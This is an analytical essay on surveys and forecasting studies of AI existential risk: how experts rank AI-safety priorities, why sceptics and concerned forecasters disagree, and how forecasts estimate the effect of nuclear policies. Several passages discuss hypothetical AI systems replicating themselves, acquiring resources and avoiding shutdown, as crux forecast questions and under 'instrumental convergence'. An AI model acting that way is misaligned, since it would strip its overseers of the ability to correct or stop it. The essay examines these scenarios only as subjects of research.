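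The commenter's point applies to the averages as well. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave far later dates for the full automation of work than the summit's dates for AGI. The middle half ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Full automation is a stricter standard than the summit's AGI, and the survey took place more than two years earlier, but who was asked probably explains much of a difference this large.

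A sharper critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, given them a reading list with memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, polled them, and then announced what "leaders and key thinkers" believed. Several widely read memos had argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, which then came first in the poll. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

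One of the organisers accepted that the respondents were a selected group, as expected at an event about existential risk, and that some had read the memos before answering. But the organiser said the team had highlighted particular memos only at the beginning and soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes. Some of the highlighted memos then did worse than others. Many respondents would have thought about these questions long before, and the organiser thought many had probably answered before reading the memos, but did not have full data on this.

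The organisers could have checked this by comparing answers given before the memos appeared with answers given afterwards. Without that comparison, the dispute depends on how easily a few memos change the mind of someone who has worked in the field for years. The votes don't help much, because people may have voted for memos they already agreed with or for ones that had just persuaded them. Concentration of power also came first in MacAskill's poll of 16 people, but that poll was taken at a meeting on the same subject in the same month, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

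If the critic's 30% is right, the overall average for human takeover would fall to zero only if the other 70% of the field averaged −0.33, which would mean they wanted less work on it, not just that they were less enthusiastic. The overall average for misaligned takeover would turn positive if the other 70% averaged anything above +0.06. The positive result for human takeover could therefore hold despite a good deal of disagreement outside the summit, but the negative result for misaligned takeover could easily change sign.

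Another commenter listed five groups that the invited cluster leaves out, including MIRI, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine-learning researchers and Anthropic. An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter suggested that a better test was whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each group, and guessed that the summit would do moderately well on it, but was more concerned that the average combined a few real intellectual leaders with many people who weren't.

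### Two readings of "on the current margin"

The critic also thought that respondents had understood the question in two ways. Some probably assumed that the whole field could grow, so they could answer "more" to everything. Others probably assumed a fixed budget, so that spending more on one danger meant spending less on another.

Suppose that half of the respondents imagined a growing field and half imagined one of fixed size, that both halves have the same priorities, and that imagining growth raises every answer by one point. The average of −0.14 for misaligned takeover would then combine an average of +0.36 from the first half with −0.64 from the second. On average, the first half would favor giving the problem more resources and the second half would favor giving it fewer, only because they read the question differently.

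The gaps between the dangers' scores are more reliable. Human takeover scored 0.92 points above misaligned takeover, and in this example the gap would be the same under either reading. So the answers are decent evidence that respondents would rather see the next dollar go to preventing human takeover, but weak evidence that they want less spent on misalignment.

### Effectiveness and neglect

Even when a question about where additional resources should go is clear, answers to it combine beliefs about how well a kind of work succeeds and how much of it others are already doing. One respondent considered all the issues extremely important and answered mainly by which seemed most neglected. Another wanted the field to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, which is a belief about counterfactual impact.

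A simple model shows how the two beliefs can hide each other. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a channel does the same amount of good. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to the channel's effectiveness divided by its current funding:

**value of the next $1 million = effectiveness / current funding in millions**

Two donors, Maria and Omar, use this formula with invented scores for effectiveness. Maria thinks technical research is more effective, and Omar thinks policy is. They also differ in what spending they count. Maria includes alignment research that AI companies pay for themselves, while Omar leaves it out and includes a wider range of policy organisations.

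| | Technical research | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | 10 / 100 = 0.10 | 5 / 25 = 0.20 |
| Omar | 5 / 50 = 0.10 | 10 / 50 = 0.20 |

Maria and Omar would both tell a survey that policy should get more funding, and they would agree that the next million dollars would do twice as much good on policy as on technical research. Yet they have opposite priors about which channel is more effective. If donors followed their advice and gave policy another $40 million, the next million there would be worth 0.08 to Maria and 0.11 to Omar, so Maria would then favor technical research while Omar would still favor policy.

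This difference affects how easily a disagreement can be resolved. Maria and Omar could quickly settle their disagreement about funding by agreeing on what to count. Their beliefs about effectiveness are much harder to test, but nothing in their answers suggests that they disagree about it.

### Why it is hard to know which goals to fund

Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, raised the deeper problem that a donor may be unsure whether achieving a goal would help at all. In a 2020 post for the organisation, he asked whether tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by giving an advantage to AI development in other states. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* cites the question as an example of how uncertain the organisation was at the time about which interventions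 would help.

Muehlhauser called such aims "intermediate goals". *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) defines them as more specific than reducing the existential risk from AI accidents, but less specific than a particular intervention. It compares them to developing a better or cheaper malaria vaccine in global health. A better malaria vaccine is clearly good, though, whereas tighter AI regulation might not be.

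When it is uncertain whether a policy would lower or raise existential risk, increasing its chance of success can matter very little. Suppose that tighter regulation has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by one. On average it lowers the risk by 0.2 points, so work that adds one percentage point to its chance of passing lowers the risk by an average of 0.002 points. If the chances were 50% each, the work would have no average benefit, however much it raised the chance of passing.

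In 2021, Muehlhauser wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people and found very little consensus about which would do more good than harm. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would lower existential risk, whether anyone could reliably align a superhuman system built with familiar methods, and how AI was most likely to cause a catastrophe. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion.

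Muehlhauser gave two reasons why money hadn't fixed this. He estimated that only a few thousand people gave the long-term future top priority, and very few of them had the skills to work on AI governance. It was also hard to break the problem into projects for researchers who didn't share that outlook. He therefore advised many people to build credibility and experience for a possible "crunch time", when governments and companies would make the decisions that mattered most. Ngo also argued for having advisers ready before a crisis, but Muehlhauser's advice applies even to people who don't yet know what they would recommend.

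A commenter replied that identifying good goals was not so difficult. One was to make sure that people with influence over AI were well equipped to make decisions when it mattered. That goal would justify, for example, clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI. The commenter had seen little published work of this sort and had heard from several research organisations that nobody was doing it. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount in private, but that it usually convinced only those already sympathetic to its conclusions. Even the commenter's goal was disputed, often because people doubted it would be decisive rather than because they thought it harmful.

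That exchange contains two objections. Someone who thinks a goal might be harmful is worried about h, the risk that the work adds, and should want evidence about side effects. Someone who thinks the goal won't be decisive gives it a low f, the share of the risk that achieving it would remove, so better evidence that the goal is safe wouldn't change their mind.

### The 2022 survey of intermediate goals

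Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities to survey opinion on goals for AI governance. In October and November 2022, MichaelA and MaxRa wrote to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about the field, and 107 replied. Respondents gave their views on funding each of 53 intermediate goals and could suggest others. They also estimated the existential risk from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

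The most useful addition was a question about each respondent's "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity could get lasting good outcomes from AI. People may disagree about a goal because they have different plans. Methods for checking whether a country is secretly training a model are extremely valuable if the plan is an agreement between the United States and China, but matter much less if the plan is for one careful company to build aligned AI before anyone else. A slowdown that binds only that company could make the second plan fail. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues make the same connection in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, writing that the choice of policy objectives "depends greatly on one's strategic vision".

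The published announcement contains none of the ratings. Rethink Priorities put the summary in a folder that people had to request access to. In July 2023 it opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept its policy on how readers may share the contents, so outsiders can't easily cite the ratings when they argue about a goal. The clearest public account of this group's disagreements around that time is Muehlhauser's, which covers the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment.

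The ratings in Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* would be out of date as a guide to current priorities. A co-author later noted that respondents had answered before the release of ChatGPT, and that events since then had opened policy opportunities missing from the survey. The co-author still recommended it as an overview for people who already knew the basics.

### Endorsing a measure and ranking it

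Six months later, people in much the same field appeared to agree about almost everything they were asked in a survey. The Centre for the Governance of AI asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports that 51 replied and that, on average, 85% of them agreed with each statement. Only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement, and the average rating was 1.39 on a scale from −2 to +2.

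| Practice | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before releasing a powerful model | 1.9 |
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Keep information as secure as an intelligence agency would, eventually | 1.4 |
| Don't release a model much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Notify other companies before releasing a powerful model | 0.4 |

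Muehlhauser was one of the respondents who agreed to be named, along with Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky and Jess Whittlestone. He described a field with very little consensus, while this survey found broad consensus. Both can be true because the questions were different. Muehlhauser had to decide where to spend a limited budget, while the 51 experts could agree with all 50 statements without having to choose between them.

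Anna and Tom could likewise both support a crossing guard and speed bumps, and disagree only about how to spend one free evening. Agreement that something should happen suggests that f is reasonably high and h is reasonably low, but it is almost no evidence about p.

Vague wording also made agreement easier, as the researchers who ran the survey suspected. The statement on pausing applies only to "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", so both Amodei, who rejects a general pause, and a campaigner who thinks companies passed that point years ago could agree with it. The statements also did not specify whether companies should act now or only as they approached AGI. Respondents did not have to give reasons, and the median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50.

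The small remaining differences are hard to interpret. Employees of AI companies agreed more strongly on average than academics or people in civil society, perhaps because they understood the practices better or knew that their employers already followed many of them. On pausing, company staff averaged 1.4 and everyone else 1.9. A sceptic about voluntary promises would predict this gap, but it was not statistically significant in such a small sample.

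Later surveys came closer to asking about effectiveness. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) draws on 76 respondents to identify measures that would work. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists which technical challenges, "if tackled", would most reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. This wording lets respondents assume that the research succeeds, so their answers need not reflect how likely it is to succeed. The survey defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, so an expert could give the highest rating to work that prevents expensive cyberattacks but has no bearing on extinction. Respondents also chose which research areas to assess according to their own expertise, and people tend to think well of the field they chose.

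### Questions that would reveal priors

To find out what people believe about impact channels, researchers would have to ask about each part of the judgement separately, before describing any particular proposal.

| Question | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|
| Of 100 serious campaigns for a new technology safety law, how many succeed within five years? | The prior for policy work |
| Which past campaigns did you have in mind? | The reference class |
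| If such a law passed, by how many percentage points would existential risk fall? | f × R |
| By how many points would another $10 million raise its chance of passing? | p |
| By how many points might the same campaign raise existential risk? | h |
| How much money does this kind of work already get? | Beliefs about neglect |
| How would your answers change if you knew that AGI would arrive in 2029, or in 2045? | The influence of timelines |

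Matching questions about technical research and movement-building would allow a comparison. The first two rows matter most, because researchers can check some of the answers. If one person says 30 campaigns in 100 succeed and another says 3, they can look up the campaigns each had in mind. They may find that they disagree about history, or that they were thinking of different kinds of campaign, such as seat belts and nuclear disarmament.

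The last row would help explain the split over misaligned AI. If people who expect AGI in 2040 said that expecting it in 2029 would make them want much more alignment work, their timelines would explain at least part of their priorities. If they said it wouldn't, something else must explain the split. People aren't always good at predicting how they would change their minds, but their guesses would still be better evidence than a correlation.

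Many respondents would have little basis for answering these questions in percentage points, though researchers have asked forecasters to estimate the effects of some nuclear and biological policies this way. A shorter survey could add just one question, asking whether technical research or policy work should get the next $1 million if each had $50 million and no other funding. Maria, who told the first survey that policy needed more money, would now choose technical research, while Omar would still choose policy.

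## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people would keep their beliefs about existential risk after weeks of argument with people who disagreed, which a survey can't show. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated a range of risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

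Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI before and had too little time to absorb them, since they had only a couple of months to cover AI and a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023, the Institute ran a smaller, more intensive study called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results at length, and the journal Risk Analysis published a version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

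### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the Institute expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended some of the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

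The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than Bostrom's. It excludes a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship over a prosperous world, although that was the danger leaders of the field most wanted more work on in 2026.

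| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end, but the debate explains only part of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned without joining the study. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's mean fell slightly even though its median rose.

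### Whether the two groups understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups' lists matched well. This suggests that the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding that better explanations might have resolved. As reasons for less concern, both groups wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk rests mostly on theory. As reasons for more concern, both wrote that alignment is a hard technical problem and that competition could make developers careless.

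A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that when the sceptics listed the best arguments for concern, they left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics may therefore have learned most of the individual arguments without seeing why the other group treated disaster as the default. Rosenberg and colleagues say they have moderate evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement, and accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

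### How to score a crux

The groups might also have disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things to happen by 2030. To test this, the researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. A crux in this study could matter to only one side, unlike the double crux Ngo and Pace had looked for, which has to matter to both people.

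For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate the risk if it didn't happen, because the numbers have to fit together:

**current estimate = (chance of yes × estimate if yes) + (chance of no × estimate if no)**

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will replicate itself and avoid being shut down, in which case she would raise her estimate to 28%. If AI doesn't do this, her estimate must fall to about 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. If she expected to end up above 20% either way, her estimate should already be higher. The same reasoning limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that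 they will later raise it above 1%.

The value of information is the average amount by which learning the answer would reduce a person's uncertainty. The study's figures use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%:

**H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀ (1 − p)**

Alice's uncertainty is now H(20%) = 0.2173. It would rise to 0.2575 after a yes and fall to 0.1888 after a no, for an average of 0.2128 when weighted by the probability she gives each answer. The value of information is the difference, 0.0045, or about 2% of what she would gain by learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A question can also score zero, as in an example from *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public data and code for the study. Eve puts the risk at 3% and sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or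 injures at least 100 people by 2030. Her estimate would stay at 3% whether or not the attack happened, so the question has no value to her as a crux.

The value of discrimination is how much, on average, the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. The clearest case in the study involves a sceptic and a concerned participant, with the aliases Blake and Yael. The question was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

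| | Chance of yes | Risk estimate now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

Yael and Blake would move closer together only if the answer were no. A yes would widen the gap between them, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's odds into a single 22% chance of a yes. Weighting the two possible gaps by that chance gives an average of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. The researchers instead measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gave a reduction of 5.35%, or about 1.2 points.

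Even this small convergence depends on Yael expecting too much from AI by 2030. Her current estimate of the risk is already the average of her two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If the true chance of a yes on the crux is 31.5%, as she believes, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. If it is 15%, as Blake believes, the expected gap shrinks to about 20.9.

### What would change their minds by 2030

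The METR question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. But answering it would close only about 5% of a typical gap, which suggests that expectations about the next few years explain little of the disagreement. The researchers didn't ask how people would react to several surprising events at once, though, and a combination of events might explain much more than any single one. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 wouldn't settle the METR question, because the question also requires evidence that models can copy themselves and avoid being shut down.

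The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk after four possible events. The medians come from different people, so they may not satisfy the weighted-average rule exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 32.4% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
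| Two major powers declare war on each other | 40% | 18.9% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Sceptics would become ten times more worried if someone demonstrated the dangerous abilities, but the median sceptic gave such a demonstration a 1% chance. Near-term economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of how AI is going, would change neither median estimate.

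The question in the second row was whether three of five researchers, including Paul Christiano, Neel Nanda and Richard Ngo, would become less worried. If they did, the concerned group would be greatly reassured, but the median sceptic would be unmoved. If they stayed worried, the concerned group would become more worried, so the question was expected to widen the disagreement. Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, those people were superforecasters.

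These conditional estimates are also fragile. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about an hour on a similar question, the figure was 17%, lower than the group's estimate of the risk without such events. Perhaps participants first thought about how dangerous such AI would be and later about how strongly governments would respond. A reader on LessWrong also found some of the Forecasting Research Institute's question definitions confusing, and people who interpret a question differently may give different answers even if they agree about AI.

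### The next thousand years

The groups disagreed much less when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms: AI causing extinction, halving the world's population, or reducing human wellbeing to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
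| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

This agreement comes from both including lesser harms and extending the period. Including lesser harms before 2100 reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to less than five, although the gap grows from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduces the ratio to 1.3 and the gap to 10 points. The sceptics still doubted that extinction was likely, but they thought something terrible was quite likely and would probably come later or leave survivors.

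Both groups expected AI to become very capable, giving roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Some sceptics thought the remaining few percent of tasks would keep people essential for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also expected AI to gain physical abilities more slowly than mental ones.

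The two groups also expected society to respond differently to AI, which explains part of the gap between their risk estimates. The median sceptic saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, whether because of coordinated decisions, high costs or something else, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. Sceptics also expected people to notice dangerous behaviour and react in time, while concerned participants expected commercial and political competition to prevent this. These are partly beliefs about how well policy works, so the groups' risk estimates already reflect some of their disagreement about strategy.

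When people expect the danger to come affects their strategy, even if they agree on roughly how large the total risk is. Someone who expects most of it after 2200 has a good reason to strengthen institutions that later generations can use. This reasoning is close to Beckstead's case for broad work. There is more reason to work on particular AI systems and laws now if nearly all of the danger is expected before 2100.

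### Trust in multi-step arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that went beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that detailed theories about the future usually fail. Concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

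A participant with the alias Teshi explained how the choice of default outcome affects the risk estimate. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 70% chance, the risk is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with a 70% chance, the risk is about 83%. Both calculations multiply five probabilities, so distrust of long arguments doesn't by itself favour the sceptics. They also need a reason to treat survival as the default, just as the concerned group needs one for extinction.

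Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what the difference meant. One said researchers should check whether the concerned group trusted such arguments on other subjects before calling it a difference in worldview, since it could be special pleading for a favourite idea. Another thought the difference came from the subject, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. A third replied that long arguments about the future usually fail, whoever has to make them, and that an argument is probably too weak if it can't move good forecasters even to 1% or 2%. This last objection is serious, but its force depends on whether skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to events decades away. Most of the evidence for that skill comes from questions about geopolitics that resolved within two years.

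*Why They Disagree* (2025) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast. It traced the dispute about existential risk mainly to causal beliefs. One side thinks engineers can design complex systems to behave as intended, while the other expects dangerous behaviour to emerge that nobody designed. The paper found little disagreement about moral values. Podcast guests are hardly a representative sample, but the finding fits the adversarial collaboration, where participants mostly argued about what AI and people would do.

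### Why informed people did not converge

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, rational people must reach the same final estimates. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that they must start with identical priors, and that their estimates and rationality must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

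For example, suppose Anna and Tom once had identical beliefs about councils and now differ only because they have seen different councils at work. When Tom says that a petition has a one in five chance of succeeding, Anna learns that he has seen something encouraging, even if he never describes it. She raises her estimate, and Tom lowers his when he hears how pessimistic she still is. They learn a little more about what the other knows from each new estimate, until their estimates match.

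The participants in the adversarial collaboration saw each other's estimates and reasons, but they didn't share priors. They also had limited trust in each other's reasoning, as the question about alignment researchers shows. A sceptic who thinks those researchers reason badly will learn little from their estimates. The same paper notes that assuming identical priors is problematic in practice, and that people may struggle to make their honest estimates common knowledge.

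In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson argued that rational people can't explain their disagreement by different priors alone. They must also disagree about where those priors came from. Suppose Anna learns that she is pessimistic about councils only because she inherited a gloomy temperament, and that she could just as easily have inherited Tom's cheerful one. Her pessimism is then not evidence about councils, so she has no reason to prefer her prior to his. She can reasonably keep it only if she thinks its source was more likely than his to produce accurate beliefs.

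Real people don't meet Hanson's standard either. They can't list everything that shaped their beliefs, and someone who knows that a belief came from their friends may still be unable to imagine thinking otherwise. But his argument suggests that both groups could usefully ask why their own background should make them better judges of AI. Sceptics could point to their forecasting records, though several concerned participants also had strong records, and concerned participants could point to their knowledge of AI. Rosenberg and colleagues list professional training, personality and social incentives as other possible influences. They noticed that sceptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, which may be a sign of conscientiousness, but nobody knows whether conscientious people judge AI risk better.

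### Whose forecasts have been more accurate

The tournament's shorter-term questions allow a partial check of the forecasters' accuracy. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'.

One question is not enough to show which group forecasts better. When the Institute scored the tournament's early questions in 2025, it found no clear difference in overall accuracy between the two groups, although both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Accuracy also didn't clearly differ between people who saw a high long-run risk and people who saw a low one. So neither group's record so far shows that its prior came from a better source.

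The mistakes about AI progress give sceptics a reason to reconsider dates such as 2450, but they needn't raise their estimates of extinction risk by much. Many sceptics already expected very capable AI this century and doubted that it would try to kill everyone or be able to. Unexpected AI progress in mathematics is weak evidence on either point. Most of the collaboration's questions run until 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute says it is unclear how much accuracy on those should affect trust in forecasts for 2100.

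### How much one evening changed people's estimates

People who haven't heard the arguments can change their minds quickly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who runs MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, after which the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

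The mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from ranges such as 40–60%, so a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by 20 points.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
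| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern may help explain why the adversarial collaboration changed so little. Its participants already knew the main arguments, or learned them early, so most of what they heard later was familiar. But the Harvard result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to give the speaker's answer. Only two experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance, and nobody checked whether any of the changes lasted.

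Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives some support to the idea that experts disagree partly because some are unfamiliar with the arguments. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and protection from shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could be because learning about the arguments makes people worried, or because worried people seek them out. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration understood instrumental convergence well and still put the risk near 0.1%, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

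### What the estimates reveal about interventions

All of this concerns the size of the risk, which does not necessarily affect how strategies rank against each other when they address the same danger. The collaboration covered interventions only briefly, through questions about a few possible policies and one technical breakthrough.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned risk estimate (if yes / if no) | Sceptical risk estimate (if yes / if no) |
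|---|---|---|---|
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| A body including the US and China promotes AI safety standards | 25% / 15% | 17% / 22.2% | 0.10% / 0.12% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Researchers find a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

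The concerned group's risk estimates were 22 percentage points lower for a world where alignment had been solved and about 13 points lower for one where there had been a pause. These differences may not show how much risk each event would remove, because participants mostly estimated the risk in a world where the event had happened, taking into account whatever else they could infer from it. For example, a government may pass a strict law because AI has already done something frightening.

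Suppose there are two equally likely futures, a calm one with a 5% risk and an alarming one with a 35% risk. A law would cut the risk by a fifth in either future, but it has a 10% chance of passing in the calm one and a 90% chance in the alarming one. The average risk is then about 26% if the law passes and 8% if it doesn't. A forecaster would be right to give these two numbers, but they don't show that the law is harmful, since it lowers the risk in both futures. The same problem can make a policy look too good. Countries that manage to enforce a pause are probably good at cooperating in other ways, which would lower the risk even without the pause.

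The researchers also did not ask how much one more advocate or researcher would raise the chance of any of these events. That increase is p in the formula for the value of work. The biggest disagreement in the table is over whether the US government would require testing. Concerned participants thought this far more likely than sceptics did, but neither group's median risk estimate would change if it happened.

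A low risk estimate can reflect great confidence in policy. Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the answers are close to the baseline risk. The question in the adversarial collaboration had no such condition, so a sceptic who thought that unrestricted AI carried a 5% risk, and that governments would prevent 98% of it, would have answered 0.1%. That person might value policy work more than someone who answered 20% and thought governments were helpless. One sceptic in the study thought a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity was so unacceptable that it warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance.

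## Forecasting how much a policy would reduce nuclear and biological risk

The adversarial collaboration could not isolate the effect of a policy such as a pause in AI research. To do that, researchers can ask a forecaster how likely a defined catastrophe is, and how likely it would be if governments adopted a stated policy and nothing else changed except as a result of it. The difference between the two probabilities expresses the forecaster's belief about an impact channel as a number.

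Anna might put the chance that a car hits a child outside the school this year at 4%, or 1% if the council builds speed bumps. She believes speed bumps would remove three quarters of the risk (f in the formula for the value of work), which is three percentage points (f × R). Tom might answer 0.8% and 0.2%. He agrees with Anna about the fraction of the risk that speed bumps would remove, but expects them to prevent only a fifth as many accidents.

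### The 2024 nuclear study

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) applied this method to nuclear war in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. The Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, a nuclear-policy group, surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. They defined a nuclear catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period, and asked how likely one was by 2045, a century after Hiroshima. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%, so experts disagreed with each other more than the median expert disagreed with the median superforecaster.

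In a second survey, almost all of the same people considered six policies. The researchers told them to count only each policy's effects, not what its adoption would reveal about relations between states.

| Policy | Experts' median cut in risk (middle half) | Superforecasters' median cut (middle half) | Experts who expected no benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis communications network joining all nuclear-armed states | 25% (10–51%) | 15% (5–29%) | 11% |
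| Failsafe reviews, in which each state looks for ways it might use nuclear weapons by accident or mistake | 20% (6–39%) | 10% (2–25%) | 22% |
| Joint risk assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% (4–40%) | 7% (2–17%) | 22% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% (0–33%) | 5% (0–20%) | 39% |
| The US president loses sole authority to order a nuclear strike | 10% (0–25%) | 3% (0–17%) | 36% |
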